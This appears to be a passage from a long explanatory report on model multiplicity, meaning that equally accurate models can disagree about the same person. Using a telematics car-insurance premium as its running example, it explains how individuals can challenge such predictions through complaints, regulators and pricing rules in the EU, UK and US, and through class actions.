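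A provider writes these documents before it knows whom a bank or employer will assess, so they cannot include a conflict ratio for each person. Frohnapfel and colleagues therefore suggest that the provider supply deployers with a tool for calculating it. They describe the ratio as one possible way to comply, and accept that asking deployers to use it goes beyond what the Act now requires. The ratio also measures disagreement between models, not accuracy, since the models can all agree on a wrong prediction.

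Even on the most generous reading, these provisions would give the information to authorities and deployers, and the applicant would have no right to it. The EU has postponed them, and they don't cover car insurance. The driver could instead cite the GDPR. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that its right to an explanation should cover how uncertain a prediction is, including any conflict between models. But under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the insurer has to explain only the procedure it applied.

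### Fairness corrections that increase the conflict

A company that changes its model to pass a group audit may make the model's predictions about individuals more arbitrary. In *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict students' performance, changing only the random seed. The models mostly agreed about each student. The researchers then applied a standard correction, which narrowed the gap in error rates between groups and slightly reduced accuracy. Afterwards, the models gave consistent predictions for only about half the students, and for 20 percent the result was comparable to a coin flip.

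Adding a requirement can increase disagreement between equally accurate models, even though it rules some models out. In a simple example from Long and colleagues, a model approves everyone whose score is above a threshold, and the single most accurate threshold is 0. That threshold produces an error gap of 0.15 between two groups, but the company wants a gap of at most 0.10. Two other thresholds meet this target and are as accurate as each other. People who score between these two thresholds get a different decision depending on which one the company picks.

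In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) tested whether different methods for reducing bias change the decisions of the same people. They applied several methods to five datasets and tuned them to reach similar accuracy and fairness. Among people whose decision was changed by at least one method, fewer than 9 percent had it changed by every method. This figure depends partly on the number of methods compared, because adding a method can reduce the overlap but can't increase it. The people affected also varied between runs of the same method. On a credit dataset, one method changed the decisions of 18 percent of people in an average run, but only 0.03 percent had their decision changed in all ten runs.

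A company may still correct a model that disadvantages women or an ethnic minority, but it should measure individual conflict again afterwards. An applicant can ask whether the company corrected its model and whether the correction changed her result.

### Giving the person the benefit of the doubt

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, tested a policy that resolves every disagreement between models in the person's favour. They studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether a prisoner will return to prison for a new crime. Using records of about 17,500 releases, they built 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy and similarly small differences in error rates between groups.

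Two models picked at random gave the same prediction for 91 percent of the people released in 2019, and all 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70 percent of them, even though the models weighted the same facts quite differently. The predictions differed mostly for people close to the threshold. So a large number of comparable models doesn't prove that many people get arbitrary results, and a claimant needs to know how many of the models give the same prediction in her own case.

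Singh and Castillo then gave each person the lowest of the 78 scores. If even one model predicted that someone would not reoffend, the policy accepted that prediction. They compared the results with those of the current tool and of single scoring models trained on the new data:

| | Non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as reoffenders | Reoffenders missed |
|---|---|---|
| Current tool | 5.2% | 84.3% |
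| Single new model (average of ten) | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest of 78 scores | 27.8% | 31.1% |

The 2019 group contained 1,881 people, of whom 29 percent reoffended. Compared with a single new model, the policy would spare about 200 people a wrong label and miss about 77 more reoffenders. Not all of this difference comes from the policy, because the single models didn't have to meet the same limit on differences between groups. The policy misses far fewer reoffenders than the current tool, as Singh and Castillo stress, but the current tool labels very few people as likely to reoffend, and the policy would wrongly label more than five times as many.

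The policy had better balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy for reoffenders and for non-reoffenders) than the others Singh and Castillo tested, which were averaging the models' scores, picking a model at random and using the highest score. This result may not carry over to other settings. Singh and Castillo could not yet tell who from the later years would stay out of prison, so they trained their models on data in which about 55 percent of people had reoffended. The models therefore probably overestimated the risk for the 2019 group, and a policy that lowers everyone's score would help to correct that. Singh and Castillo reply that anyone building such a tool would face the same gap in the data. An insurer would not face it, because it learns within a year who has made a claim.

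Singh and Castillo's moral argument is easier to apply elsewhere. Prisoners can't see how the tool scores them, so they can't find out that an equally good model would have rated them lower. The policy works like an appeal that succeeds automatically, and the institution bears the consequences of its own uncertainty. They make this argument for punitive decisions, where the law already favours the accused when there is doubt. An insurer could argue that a surcharge is a price, not a punishment. If 300 of the 1,000 drivers who pay it got their 360 euros back because some model put them below 8 percent, the insurer would lose 108,000 euros, or 10.80 euros for each of its 10,000 customers, and would probably raise the basic premium to recover it.

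The rule also becomes easier to satisfy as the number of models grows. If one model out of 78 disagrees, the conflict ratio is only 0.013, and a pool of 1,000 models would contain more that disagree. An insurer could limit this by fixing the pool in advance and waiving the surcharge only when the ratio is above, say, 0.2.

### Sending disputed cases to a person

The model can also abstain when the conflict is high. A driver without a score pays the basic premium, but a loan applicant without a decision gets no loan, so abstaining usually means that a human decides.

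Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) studied a system of this kind in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*. It combines several models and sends a case to an expert if their combined score is near the threshold or if small changes to the data would alter their predictions. Compared with checking a single model, this let far fewer wrong predictions through unreviewed, with a moderate increase in the number of reviews. However, Banerjee and colleagues assume the expert is always right, and an underwriter who sees only the driver's score and trip log has no more information than the models did. The system also can't catch cases in which all the models agree and are wrong.

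The time needed for reviews depends on the level of conflict that triggers one. Suppose an insurer with 10,000 customers reviewed everyone for whom at least one model gave a different prediction. If that were 30 percent of customers, as in Catalonia, the insurer would have 3,000 cases, which would take 750 hours at 15 minutes each. Reviewing only customers with a ratio above 0.3 would take much less time.

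*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports an experiment testing whether human decision makers pass a model's arbitrariness on to the person they are judging. It took place at a selective US university that received 19,545 applications in its 2022 admissions cycle. The researchers built two models with the same features and similar accuracy, one trained on a single year of past admissions and the other on two. Each model scored applicants from 1 to 10, and the scores differed for 73.2 percent of applicants. For each application, the researchers chose at random which model's score the admissions officers would see.

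Among applicants whose two scores differed, showing the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The effect didn't grow consistently as the gap between the scores widened. In this setting, there was little sign that the choice of model determined who got in.

However, the experiment could not detect small effects. It rules out an increase of more than about one percentage point, but only about 4.2 percent of these applicants got in, so a one-point increase would have raised their chances by almost a quarter. It also doesn't show whether the officers gave the score little weight in general or used it while allowing for its imprecision. They also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university didn't use the score as a cutoff. The driver's situation is almost the reverse. If software adds the surcharge,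 or an underwriter approves it after a few seconds, any arbitrariness in the model directly affects her premium.

### Averaging the models or drawing lots

A company can also combine its models by averaging their scores or taking a majority vote. Long and colleagues prove that, with their method of averaging, the probability that two combined models disagree falls exponentially as each includes more models. Small combinations can still disagree. If 62 percent of all comparable models would refuse an applicant, a majority of five randomly chosen models would approve her 28 percent of the time. With 25 models the figure is about 11 percent, and with 101 it is below 1 percent.

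The larger combination gives her a stable answer, but it may be the wrong one. If her data warrant approval, voting has turned a 62 percent chance of a wrong refusal into near certainty. Averaging is worth using because it often makes predictions more accurate overall, but it adds no information about her. A company could use it to report a conflict ratio near zero without resolving the doubt about her case. Singh and Castillo add that combined models are harder to interpret, which would make it harder to explain a decision to the person it affects.

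Averaging isn't always the most accurate choice, either. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) compares several remedies on a dataset about people moving house. Compared with averaging the scores, picking a model at random lowered accuracy by about 4 percent, while using the best single model raised it by 2.6 percent. Pairwise reconciliation, which finds where two models disagree and corrects the predictions there, raised accuracy by about as much as the best single model and cut disagreement by 96 percent. It resembles the procedure Roth and colleagues proposed, and it has an advantage over voting because it uses actual outcomes to decide what to correct.

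Drawing lots instead aims to make the arbitrariness open and share it out. Suppose comparable models split evenly over two drivers, and the insurer's model happens to put one above the threshold and the other below. If the insurer keeps the model for ten years and their driving doesn't change, one pays 3,600 euros in surcharges and the other pays nothing. With a fresh draw each year, each would pay about 1,800 euros on average. A lottery helps less with a single loan application, because the loser is no better off than before. Applicants would also try again until they won unless the lender limited the number of attempts. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reports that the public is sceptical of deliberate randomness in decisions, and cites research that found a strong aversion to it among users. Using a language model that answers the same question differently each time amounts to an undisclosed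 lottery.

### Is one arbitrary model any worse?

An insurer might reply that it has to use some model, and that using the same one for everyone is at least consistent. The driver has no better claim to the model that favours her than another customer has to the one that favours him. This objection is serious because if the lender switched between its two equally accurate models, it would still refuse 160 applicants who would have repaid, just different ones.

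The driver should therefore not ask the insurer to use the other model. But the lender in this example could run both models and approve everyone whom either one approves. That would give a loan to all 1,600 applicants who would repay, without approving any more defaulters, because both models refuse the same 240. Real models would also disagree about some defaulters, so leniency would have a downside, as it does in Catalonia. Still, once a company can identify the people whose result depends on its choice of model, it can treat them more carefully than the rest.

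Consistency also becomes more harmful when many companies use the same model. Suppose five lenders each refuse 20 percent of applicants. If their refusals are independent, about 3 applicants in 10,000 will be refused by all five (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). If all five use the same model, 2,000 will. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) measures this effect by dividing the observed rate of refusal everywhere by the rate expected if refusals were independent, which gives 0.2 / 0.00032 = 625 in this example. In practice, refusals are never fully independent, since someone with large unpaid debts will look risky to any sensible lender. But an applicant whom 38 of 100 comparable models would approve has a good chance of getting a loan if the five lenders use different models, and no chance if they all rely on the model that refused her.

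## Challenging an insurance price

The driver's premium can be too high even if her score is right, because the premium depends on more than her expected claims. She should find out what else the insurer included in the price before deciding what to dispute.

### How an insurer builds a premium

An insurer typically predicts how many claims a customer will make and how much each will cost. It multiplies the two figures, adds its running costs and a profit margin, and may then adjust the result for how likely the customer is to leave:

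premium = (expected number of claims × average cost of a claim) + costs + margin + demand-based adjustment

Suppose a claim costs the hypothetical driver's insurer 9,000 euros on average, and each customer pays 180 euros towards its costs and 90 euros towards its profit. A customer with a 7 percent risk would pay 630 + 180 + 90 = 900 euros. The hypothetical driver's risk is 9 percent, so her expected claims are 810 euros and her premium should be 1,080 euros. She pays 1,260 euros, the right price for an 11 percent risk.

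The extra 180 euros has two likely explanations, and the renewal letter would look the same under either. The insurer charges everyone whose risk is above 8 percent the same price, so if their average risk is 11 percent, she may be helping to pay for the riskier drivers in her class. Or the insurer may have added the 180 euros because it expects her to renew without comparing offers.

An insurer can add telematics features such as night trips to its claims models, alongside the driver's age and car, or it can calculate a separate driving score and use it to raise or lower the ordinary premium. Many insurers present the adjustment as a discount. According to Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy*, US drivers whom an insurer considers safe may save up to 30 or 40 percent, while others save nothing. Withholding a discount can cost a driver as much as a surcharge.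 If the insurer charged everyone 1,260 euros and took off 360 for good scores, the driver and her neighbour would pay exactly what they pay now.

### How an accurate class can overcharge some of its members

In a simplified example, an insurer covers 100 drivers, each claim costs 10,000 euros, and the insurer has no other costs and makes no profit. Ninety drivers have a 4 percent risk of a claim and ten have a 14 percent risk. The insurer expects 3.6 + 1.4 = 5 claims, or 50,000 euros, so it could charge everyone 500 euros. If it knew each driver's risk exactly, it could instead charge the lower-risk drivers 400 euros and the higher-risk drivers 1,400 euros.

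Now suppose its scores wrongly put five of the low-risk drivers in the high-risk class. That class then has 15 members and expected claims of 10 × 1,400 + 5 × 400 = 16,000 euros, so each member pays about 1,067 euros.

| | Shared premium | Exact pricing | Pricing with five mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 low-risk drivers, scored correctly | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| 5 low-risk drivers, scored as high-risk | 500 | 400 | 1,067 |
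| 10 high-risk drivers | 500 | 1,400 | 1,067 |

The insurer still breaks even, and the high-risk class is calibrated, because its members' average risk is 10.7 percent and the insurer charges them for that risk. But five of them pay about 667 euros too much. That money subsidizes the ten high-risk drivers, who each pay about 333 euros less than their own risk justifies. The five would have been better off if the insurer had used no scores.

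No one can find the mistake in the insurer's claims records without knowing how to divide the class. If the insurer were a thousand times larger, its high-risk class would have 15,000 members, who would make about 1,600 claims a year, as predicted. Suppose someone noticed that the app had counted many bus journeys for 5,000 of them. Those 5,000 would have made about 200 of the claims, and the other 10,000 about 1,400. A driver who suspects such a mistake can ask how often people in her class with the same problem make claims.

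### Should each driver pay for her own risk?

Insurers often defend their prices with the principle of actuarial fairness, which holds that each person should pay her own expected cost. *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* (Barry and Charpentier, 2022) traces a version of this principle to 1909, when the Kansas insurance regulator called a rating "not unfairly discriminatory" if it treated similar people alike. On this view, a shared premium of 500 euros is unfair to the 90 low-risk drivers because each of them pays 100 euros a year towards other people's accidents.

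Competition also makes a shared premium hard to sustain. If a rival offers to cover the 90 low-risk drivers for 400 euros each and they all leave, the first insurer collects 5,000 euros from the remaining ten and expects to pay out 14,000. It then has to raise its price or start sorting customers by risk too.

Opponents reply that insurance exists to share risk. Barry and Charpentier show how to split the uncertainty about claims into a part that differences between customers explain and a part that remains with the insurer:

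Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | Θ]) + E[Var(Y | Θ)]

Y is a customer's claims cost and Θ stands for everything that determines her risk. For the 100 drivers, the first term is 90,000 and the second is 4,660,000. Exact pricing therefore accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation in claims, and luck accounts for the rest. Yet exact pricing raises the premiums of ten drivers from 500 to 1,400 euros. An actuary could fairly answer that these ten still cost 3.5 times as much on average as the other 90, even though individual accidents are unpredictable.

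The argument for actuarial fairness has also been used to justify racial discrimination. Massachusetts banned racial distinctions in life insurance premiums in 1884. In 1896 Frederick Hoffman, with the support of the insurer Prudential, published mortality figures to argue that charging Black and white Americans the same would be statistically unfair. He concluded that insurers should not cover Black Americans at all. Barry and Charpentier note that he treated the difference in mortality as innate, where others would have looked for social and environmental causes.

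People can object to an insurance price in three ways. The five misclassified drivers can object that their class doesn't reflect real risk. The man whose house number contains a letter can object that his class reflects a correlation that isn't causal. The nurse on night shifts can object that the class reflects a real cause that society should not let insurers charge for.

It can be hard to tell the second and third types apart. In US hearings on credit-based premiums, insurers said good credit scores reflected careful behaviour. Public representatives argued that the scores predicted whether people would file a claim after an accident, not whether they would have an accident. People with little money may have to claim for damage that others pay for themselves. Someone challenging a price can therefore ask exactly what a feature predicts, and why.

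Finer pricing may also make cover unaffordable for the riskiest drivers, according to van Bekkum, Zuiderveen Borgesius and Heskes (2024), in *AI, insurance, discrimination and unfair differentiation*. They report that the Dutch insurers' association checks for this every year and had found no evidence of it in the Netherlands. In the United Kingdom, many young drivers can afford cover only because telematics lets them show that they drive well. Exclusion matters more when the insurance is essential and when other insurers will not offer it. Car insurance is essential for most drivers, but those who dislike telematics can often still get cover without it. Charpentier and Vamparys (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Personalization of Insurance*, find that pricing based on individual behaviour has spread much less than people predicted.

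The public accepts some of this pricing. *Discrimination and AI in Insurance* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 999 Dutch adults, who rated only driving behaviour and the car's maximum speed as relatively fair bases for a premium. They considered it unfair to use a step counter, postcode or house number. Respondents preferred practices that let customers influence the premium, which suggests that they might be less favourable to charging for night shifts than for speeding, but the question about driving did not separate the two.

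The five misclassified drivers can avoid this dispute, because one side thinks they should pay 400 euros and the other 500, and neither has a reason to charge them 1,067. The nurse's score may be accurate, so she has to enter the dispute and argue that the insurer should spread the cost of night driving among its customers.

### What the evidence on telematics shows

The strongest evidence that telematics predicts claims comes from an insurer's own records. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) used data on more than a million customers from 2012 to 2016 to study the first major US programme in which drivers could choose to let their insurer monitor them. According to NBER's summary, *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), the scores strongly predicted later claims. Drivers who joined also made 30 percent fewer claims while monitored than afterwards.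 Monitoring evidently made people drive more safely, but much of the improvement didn't last, so a score partly measures how people drive when they know the insurer is watching.

Researchers outside the industry rarely have such data. *Joint Distributional Copula Regression for Insurance Claim Frequency and Severity via Boosting* (2026) uses a public dataset of 100,000 observations that imitates a Canadian insurer's confidential records. *Prescriptive Optimization for Adaptive Auto-insurance Pricing with Telematics Data* (2026) reports that telematics features are very predictive of whether a driver will claim, based on how much its model relies on each feature. This measure doesn't show how often the model is wrong about a particular driver.

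Insurers know which customers made claims, but researchers rarely have a record of how dangerous each trip was. According to *A Portfolio-Anchored Frequency-Severity Risk Index for Trip and Driver Assessment* (2026), telematics researchers therefore often look for risky patterns in the driving signals themselves. A driver who brakes hard at a badly designed junction can ask whether the insurer has checked that this kind of braking leads to claims.

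Insurers may also save less than the scores suggest. Van Bekkum and colleagues cite a 2017 Swiss Re survey in which safer drivers with telematics policies made 2 to 5 percent fewer claims than drivers without them, but their average claim cost 3 percent more. Their total claims costs were therefore between 2 percent lower and 1 percent higher.

The evidence that telematics can improve driving is better, although the effect depends on how the programme works. In *Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving* (2024), Delgado, Ebert and colleagues randomly assigned 2,020 customers of the US insurer Progressive to six groups. One group could earn up to $50 at the end for using their phones less, much like an ordinary telematics policy. Another received weekly messages comparing them with similar drivers. Neither measure worked on its own, but groups that received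 both messages and money reduced their handheld phone use by 15 to 21 percent relative to a control group.

ScienceBlog describes a US trial in which feedback and payments reduced speeding by 11 to 13 percent and hard braking by 16 to 21 percent. The improvement continued after the payments stopped. These results concern driving habits, and the large Australian *FEEDBACK trial* is designed to test whether such programmes also prevent crashes.

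### Separating risk from willingness to pay

The driver's first step is to find out whether her price contains a demand-based part. An insurer that wants to maximise profit from a renewal will choose the price with the highest

expected profit = (price − expected cost) × chance that the customer renews

Suppose two customers each cost the insurer 990 euros in expected claims and running costs. One compares offers every year. She has a 90 percent chance of renewing at 1,080 euros but only a 20 percent chance at 1,260, so the insurer expects to make 81 euros at the lower price and 54 at the higher one. The other customer never compares offers. She has a 95 percent chance of renewing at 1,080 euros and a 90 percent chance at 1,260, so the insurer expects to make 85.50 euros at the lower price and 243 at the higher one. It will charge her the higher price, although she poses the same risk as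 the first customer.

A good driving score can also make it easier for an insurer to do this. In the programme that Jin and Vasserman studied, only the monitoring insurer knew its drivers' scores, so it could charge safe drivers less than its rivals did and still keep a larger margin above its costs. According to NBER's summary, the insurer could have increased its profits by passing on even less of the saving. A driver who gets a discount may therefore still have a complaint about the rest of the price.

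To look for a demand-based part of her price, she can get a quote from her own insurer as a new customer, giving the same true details and asking for the same cover. She should save the quote with its date. A quote much lower than her renewal price suggests that the insurer is charging her for staying, but the difference could also arise because the new quote doesn't use her driving data. Quotes from other insurers are weaker evidence, since those insurers may have different costs or models.

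### Correcting the driving record

The next step is to check the record behind the score, and there may be a short deadline for correcting it. In the Progressive app that Delgado and colleagues used, software classified the customer as the driver or a passenger, and the customer had five days after the trip to correct it. A customer should check the log every few days. If she first looks when the renewal letter arrives, she may find months of bus journeys recorded as driving that she can no longer change in the app.

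Even if she has missed the deadline, she should send the insurer a list of the disputed trips, because in the EU an app's deadline doesn't override her right to have inaccurate data corrected. If the insurer got the trips from a data broker, as happened with General Motors drivers, she should send the correction to the broker too, because otherwise the same mistake may appear in her next insurer's quote.

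### Asking for reasons

The driver should ask the insurer in writing for:

- the expected claims cost it used for her, and the average for her class
- the main facts that put her in that class
- any part of her price that doesn't reflect risk or running costs
- the price it would offer a new customer with the same record

The first answer shows whether she is paying for riskier drivers, and the third and fourth show whether she is paying for her loyalty. An insurer may refuse to answer some of these questions. In the EU, the driver can use her data protection rights to get the facts about her, but those rights don't clearly entitle her to a breakdown of the profit margin. *From Explaining to Enabling* (Fernandes Machado and Huang, 2026) reports that Australia's financial regulator has criticised motor insurers for not telling customers clearly what drove their premium increases.

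The insurer may reply with advice on how to pay less next year. Fernandes Machado and Huang argue that such advice should meet three conditions: the model must predict a lower premium, the customer must be able to make the change, and her actual claims must be likely to meet the lower target. They tested the third condition with conformal prediction, which puts a range around each prediction. The range is designed to contain the actual outcome at least a chosen share of the time, such as 80 percent. In one flood insurance case, moving belongings upstairs lowered the predicted loss ratio from 0.46 to 0.31. But the range extended up to 0.56, higher than the original prediction, so the improvement might not be real.

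Four methods of generating advice were also tested on 98,058 synthetic telematics policies. Only 0.2 to 3.8 percent of the recommendations for the test drivers met the third condition at 80 percent confidence. This may be partly because accidents depend heavily on luck, so even a good model's predicted range is wide. Because the data were synthetic, a real insurer's advice could be better or worse. Still, before the driver rearranges her schedule to avoid night trips, she should ask the insurer to confirm in writing what her premium would be if she did.

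### Taking the complaint further

If the answers don't resolve the dispute, the driver should send a letter headed "complaint", because an insurer may treat a question about price as an ordinary enquiry. She should state the error, the premium she thinks is correct and the refund she wants. She should keep paying in the meantime, because the insurer could otherwise cancel the cover she is legally required to have.

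In the UK, an insurer normally has eight weeks to give its final response to a complaint. The customer then usually has six months to go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for her and can order the insurer to pay compensation. The ombudsman generally treats the level of a premium as a commercial decision, but it can examine whether the insurer treated her fairly and priced her policy as it would have priced anyone else's in her position. Insurers can show the ombudsman confidential pricing information that they won't show the customer.

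She should therefore make a claim the ombudsman can check, such as "You charged me for trips I didn't drive" or "you charged me more than your own rates allow." "My premium is too high" could be met with the answer that insurers may set their own prices. The five misclassified drivers could lose a complaint that was only about consistency, because the insurer charged all 15 members of the class the same. They would have to show that they didn't belong in that class.

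EU law requires member states to have out-of-court procedures for complaints about the sale of insurance, but the bodies that run them and their powers vary. Some won't review an insurer's actuarial methods, which is another reason to begin with factual errors. A financial supervisor usually doesn't decide individual disputes, though a complaint may help it notice that many customers have the same problem. In the United States, the driver can complain to her state's insurance department, which can check whether the insurer followed the rates it filed with the state.

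### Pricing rules in the EU and the UK

The best-known EU ruling on insurance prices covers only sex discrimination. EU law used to let member states exempt insurers from the ban on sex discrimination if accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the CJEU struck down that exemption, with effect from December 21, 2012. Barry and Charpentier point out that a ban on using sex can't by itself make men's and women's average premiums equal, because other features may correlate with sex.

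A person outside any protected group gains no claim from *Test-Achats*. The ruling establishes that accurate statistics aren't always a sufficient defence, but the court decided this because sex was a protected ground. In a Dutch case that van Bekkum and colleagues describe, a life insurer wanted to charge more in poorer postcodes, where people die earlier on average. The national equality body allowed it because income isn't a protected ground in Dutch law. In 2022 the Dutch consumer organisation Consumentenbond found that premiums for neighbours of the same age and sex with the same car could differ by up to 200 euros a year (van Bekkum, 2026, *Where Law meets Artificial Intelligence*).

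The UK rule on renewals is much more useful to such a person. Since January 2022, an insurer must not offer a renewing home or motor customer a higher price than it would offer an equivalent new customer through the same sales channel. In the UK, an insurer that would charge a new customer with the driver's record 1,080 could not charge her 1,260 to renew. Before the rule took effect, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, estimated that 6 million home and motor customers who paid high prices in 2018 would have saved £1.2 billion, about £200 each, by paying the average price for their risk.

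She wouldn't have to belong to any group or prove that the insurer intended to exploit her. But the rule wouldn't correct a wrong score, because the insurer would apply the same score to the equivalent new customer. It also wouldn't stop insurers from raising prices for new and existing customers together.

Ireland banned a similar practice in July 2022 but still allows discounts for new customers. In a 2023 statement, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) asked national supervisors across the EU to act against insurers that repeatedly raise prices for customers who are unlikely to leave. The driver can cite the statement in a complaint, but it doesn't give her a right to a refund.

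In August 2025 EIOPA published an opinion on AI in insurance, covering systems that the AI Act doesn't classify as high-risk, such as those that price car insurance. Under the opinion, insurers should keep records, provide human oversight, explain results in a way that suits the customer and give people who are harmed a way to seek redress. These safeguards aren't limited to protected groups. But the opinion is addressed to supervisors and explains existing law, so the driver can mainly use it as a standard for judging the insurer's response.

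### Pricing rules in the United States

Most US states forbid insurance rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Gen Re, a reinsurer, explains that discrimination is actuarially unfair when an insurer treats the same risks differently. "Unfairly discriminatory" in this context usually has little to do with protected groups, so a driver of any background can complain that she pays more than someone with the same expected costs.

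The rule has limits. State laws typically allow for practical difficulties in matching prices to costs, so a regulator may accept a class that is accurate on average even though it overcharges five members. US courts usually refuse to reconsider a rate that a regulator has approved. A claim that the insurer put the driver in the wrong class, or didn't follow its filed rates, is more likely to succeed than a challenge to the rates themselves.

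The same principle is an argument against demand-based prices, because two customers with equal expected costs shouldn't pay different amounts just because one is less likely to leave. In 2014, Maryland's regulator restricted this practice, which US insurers call price optimization, and several other states followed. In those states, the driver could ask the insurance department to check whether the extra $180 in her premium depends on her risk.

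Colorado instead concentrates on protected groups. A 2021 law forbids insurers from using outside data or predictive models that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and several other traits. The state first applied its detailed governance rules to life insurers, then extended them to car and health insurers in October 2025. A 2023 draft testing rule would have life insurers infer applicants' race from names and addresses, then compare approval rates and prices by race. Such a group audit would reveal no problem with the 15-member class if each racial group had the same share of misclassified drivers.

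The Colorado rules can still help a person outside any protected group. They require insurers to have a process for complaints about outside data and models, and to give customers information clear enough to act on an adverse decision. She could use that process to correct a mistake, although the law wouldn't forbid the price itself.

California goes further by restricting what insurers may use to set prices. Under Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, car insurance premiums depend mainly on a driver's safety record, annual mileage and years of experience. Capitol Weekly's *Driving data bill stalls…again* (2026) reports that California is the only state that doesn't allow car insurance rates based on driving data. So a telematics score that counted a Californian nurse's night trips wouldn't raise her premium, whatever group she belonged to.

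The bill AB 311 would have changed this in 2026. According to CalMatters' *AB 311* (2026), drivers could have chosen to let insurers record their speed, braking and mileage, with written consent and limits on what else insurers could collect. The state's insurance department objected that insurers might avoid responsibility for misconduct by outside data companies that the department didn't supervise. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog said that telematics scores are private by nature, while Proposition 103 requires everything that goes into a rate to be public. The Consumer Federation of America's *Oppose AB 311* (2026) accepted that telematics shows some promise for safety but criticised the lack of bias testing and transparency.

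A Senate committee held the bill on August 13, 2026, which ended its chances for the year. Careful drivers in California lose a possible discount under the current rules, but a voluntary programme can raise prices for people who stay out, although the bill's supporters had argued that it rewarded safe driving without punishing anyone. If 85 of the 90 low-risk drivers in the earlier example joined and paid 400 euros each, the five who refused, perhaps to protect their privacy, would be left in a pool with the ten high-risk drivers. The insurer would need about 1,067 euros from each of these 15 drivers to break even, even though it had not scored anyone wrongly.

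## Joint claims, regulators and bans on personalised pricing

California's ban on using driving data to set premiums protects every driver in the state, including those who would never have known they had a score. Without such a ban, people who lose money because of a prediction have to find each other, or find an association or regulator to act for them.

### Why few people sue together

Online shoppers can't see the prices on anyone else's browser, as the retail analyst Neil Saunders points out in Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026). Even customers who know about their loss have little reason to be the first to claim. Suppose a joint claim against the hypothetical driver's insurer would cost 100,000 euros, and each of the 1,000 customers who pay the surcharge could recover 360 euros. At least 278 of them must take part for the refunds to cover the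 cost. If claimants have to sign up and only 5 percent do, they can recover 18,000 euros. A claim that includes everyone who doesn't opt out would be worth up to 360,000 euros.

Hakkarainen (2021), in *Naming something collective does not make it so*, argues that the rules on who may sue don't yet recognise the groups that algorithms create. She considers existing class and representative actions too weak for such cases and wants collective oversight before a system does harm.

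### What a US court requires of a class

In a US class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of a group. Under the federal rules, the group must be too large for all its members to practically join one lawsuit, and its members must share a question of law or fact. The people who sue must be typical of the rest and able to protect their interests. If the class wants money, the judge must usually also find that the common questions outweigh the individual ones and that a class action is the best way to resolve the dispute.

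A common question is one that a court can answer for everyone at once. Whether the app counted bus journeys as driving may be a common question, but whether the insurer overcharged its customers isn't if it overcharged only some of them.

Joint claims are also harder to bring when some members have not been harmed. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to businesses could claim damages in federal court for the false flag. The other 6,332 had the same label in their files, but it had not yet caused them concrete harm. A driver probably could not claim damages in federal court for a bad risk score that no insurer has used.

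For related reasons, a federal judge in New Jersey refused to certify a class against the car insurer GEICO over its estimates of what wrecked cars had been worth, as Simpson (2026) reports in *GEICO Avoids Class Action Over Totaled Vehicle Payouts in New Jersey*. Jessica Dinicola-Ortiz's policy entitled her to her car's actual cash value. GEICO calculated this from a report that starts with the average retail price for the same make, model and year and adjusts it. She argued that an adjustment for the car's condition unlawfully reduced her payout, and that GEICO had done the same to potentially tens of thousands of other people in the state.

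Chief Judge Renée Marie Bumb let Dinicola-Ortiz pursue her own claim but found that the class members' individual issues outweighed their common ones. She relied on two rulings by the federal appeals court for the region. In *Lewis* (2024), that court held that people can sue only if they received less than their car was worth, even if the insurer's method was flawed. In *Drummond* (2025), it held that courts generally may not certify a class over whether an insurer paid class members the actual cash value of their cars.

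Suppose an insurer takes $500 off every payout without inspecting the cars. The owner of a car in excellent condition loses $500. The owner of a badly worn car may lose nothing, because a careful appraiser might have deducted at least as much. The insurer treated both owners the same way, but a court can't tell who lost money without evidence about each car.

A claim on behalf of all 15 drivers in the previous section's high-risk class would face the same objection. Only five of them overpay because of the flawed scores, so the claim would mostly represent people who gained from the mistake. A lawyer should instead define the group as customers whose logs contain bus journeys, because the court can check the logs without first deciding who was overcharged.

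Many companies also prevent class actions by contract. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court upheld a clause that made customers take their disputes to a private arbitrator one at a time. Online sellers and apps often use such clauses, though some states restrict them in insurance policies.

### What people can share when their results differ

A joint claim is easier to bring if it attacks something the company did to everyone:

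| Subject of the claim | Common to the group | Different for each person |
|---|---|---|
| A broken promise about data | The promise and the sale of the data | Whether an insurer used the data |
| A feature, such as night driving | The model and its use of the feature | How much the feature changed the price |
| A recording fault | The fault in the app | Which trips it affected |
| A prediction that doesn't fit the person | Very little | The facts that make her an exception |

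A joint claim can succeed even if customers' losses differ, provided one method can calculate them all. Suppose an insurer promised not to use the time of day to set premiums but used it anyway. An expert could remove night driving from the model, run it again on all 10,000 records and subtract each new premium from the old one. The difference might be 360 euros for one customer and zero for another. This should be easier than the GEICO dispute, because the insurer's files contain every fact its model used. The insurer could still object that without the surcharges it would have raised everyone's premium by 36 euros to recover the same revenue. If the court accepted that, each 360-euro refund would fall to 324 euros.

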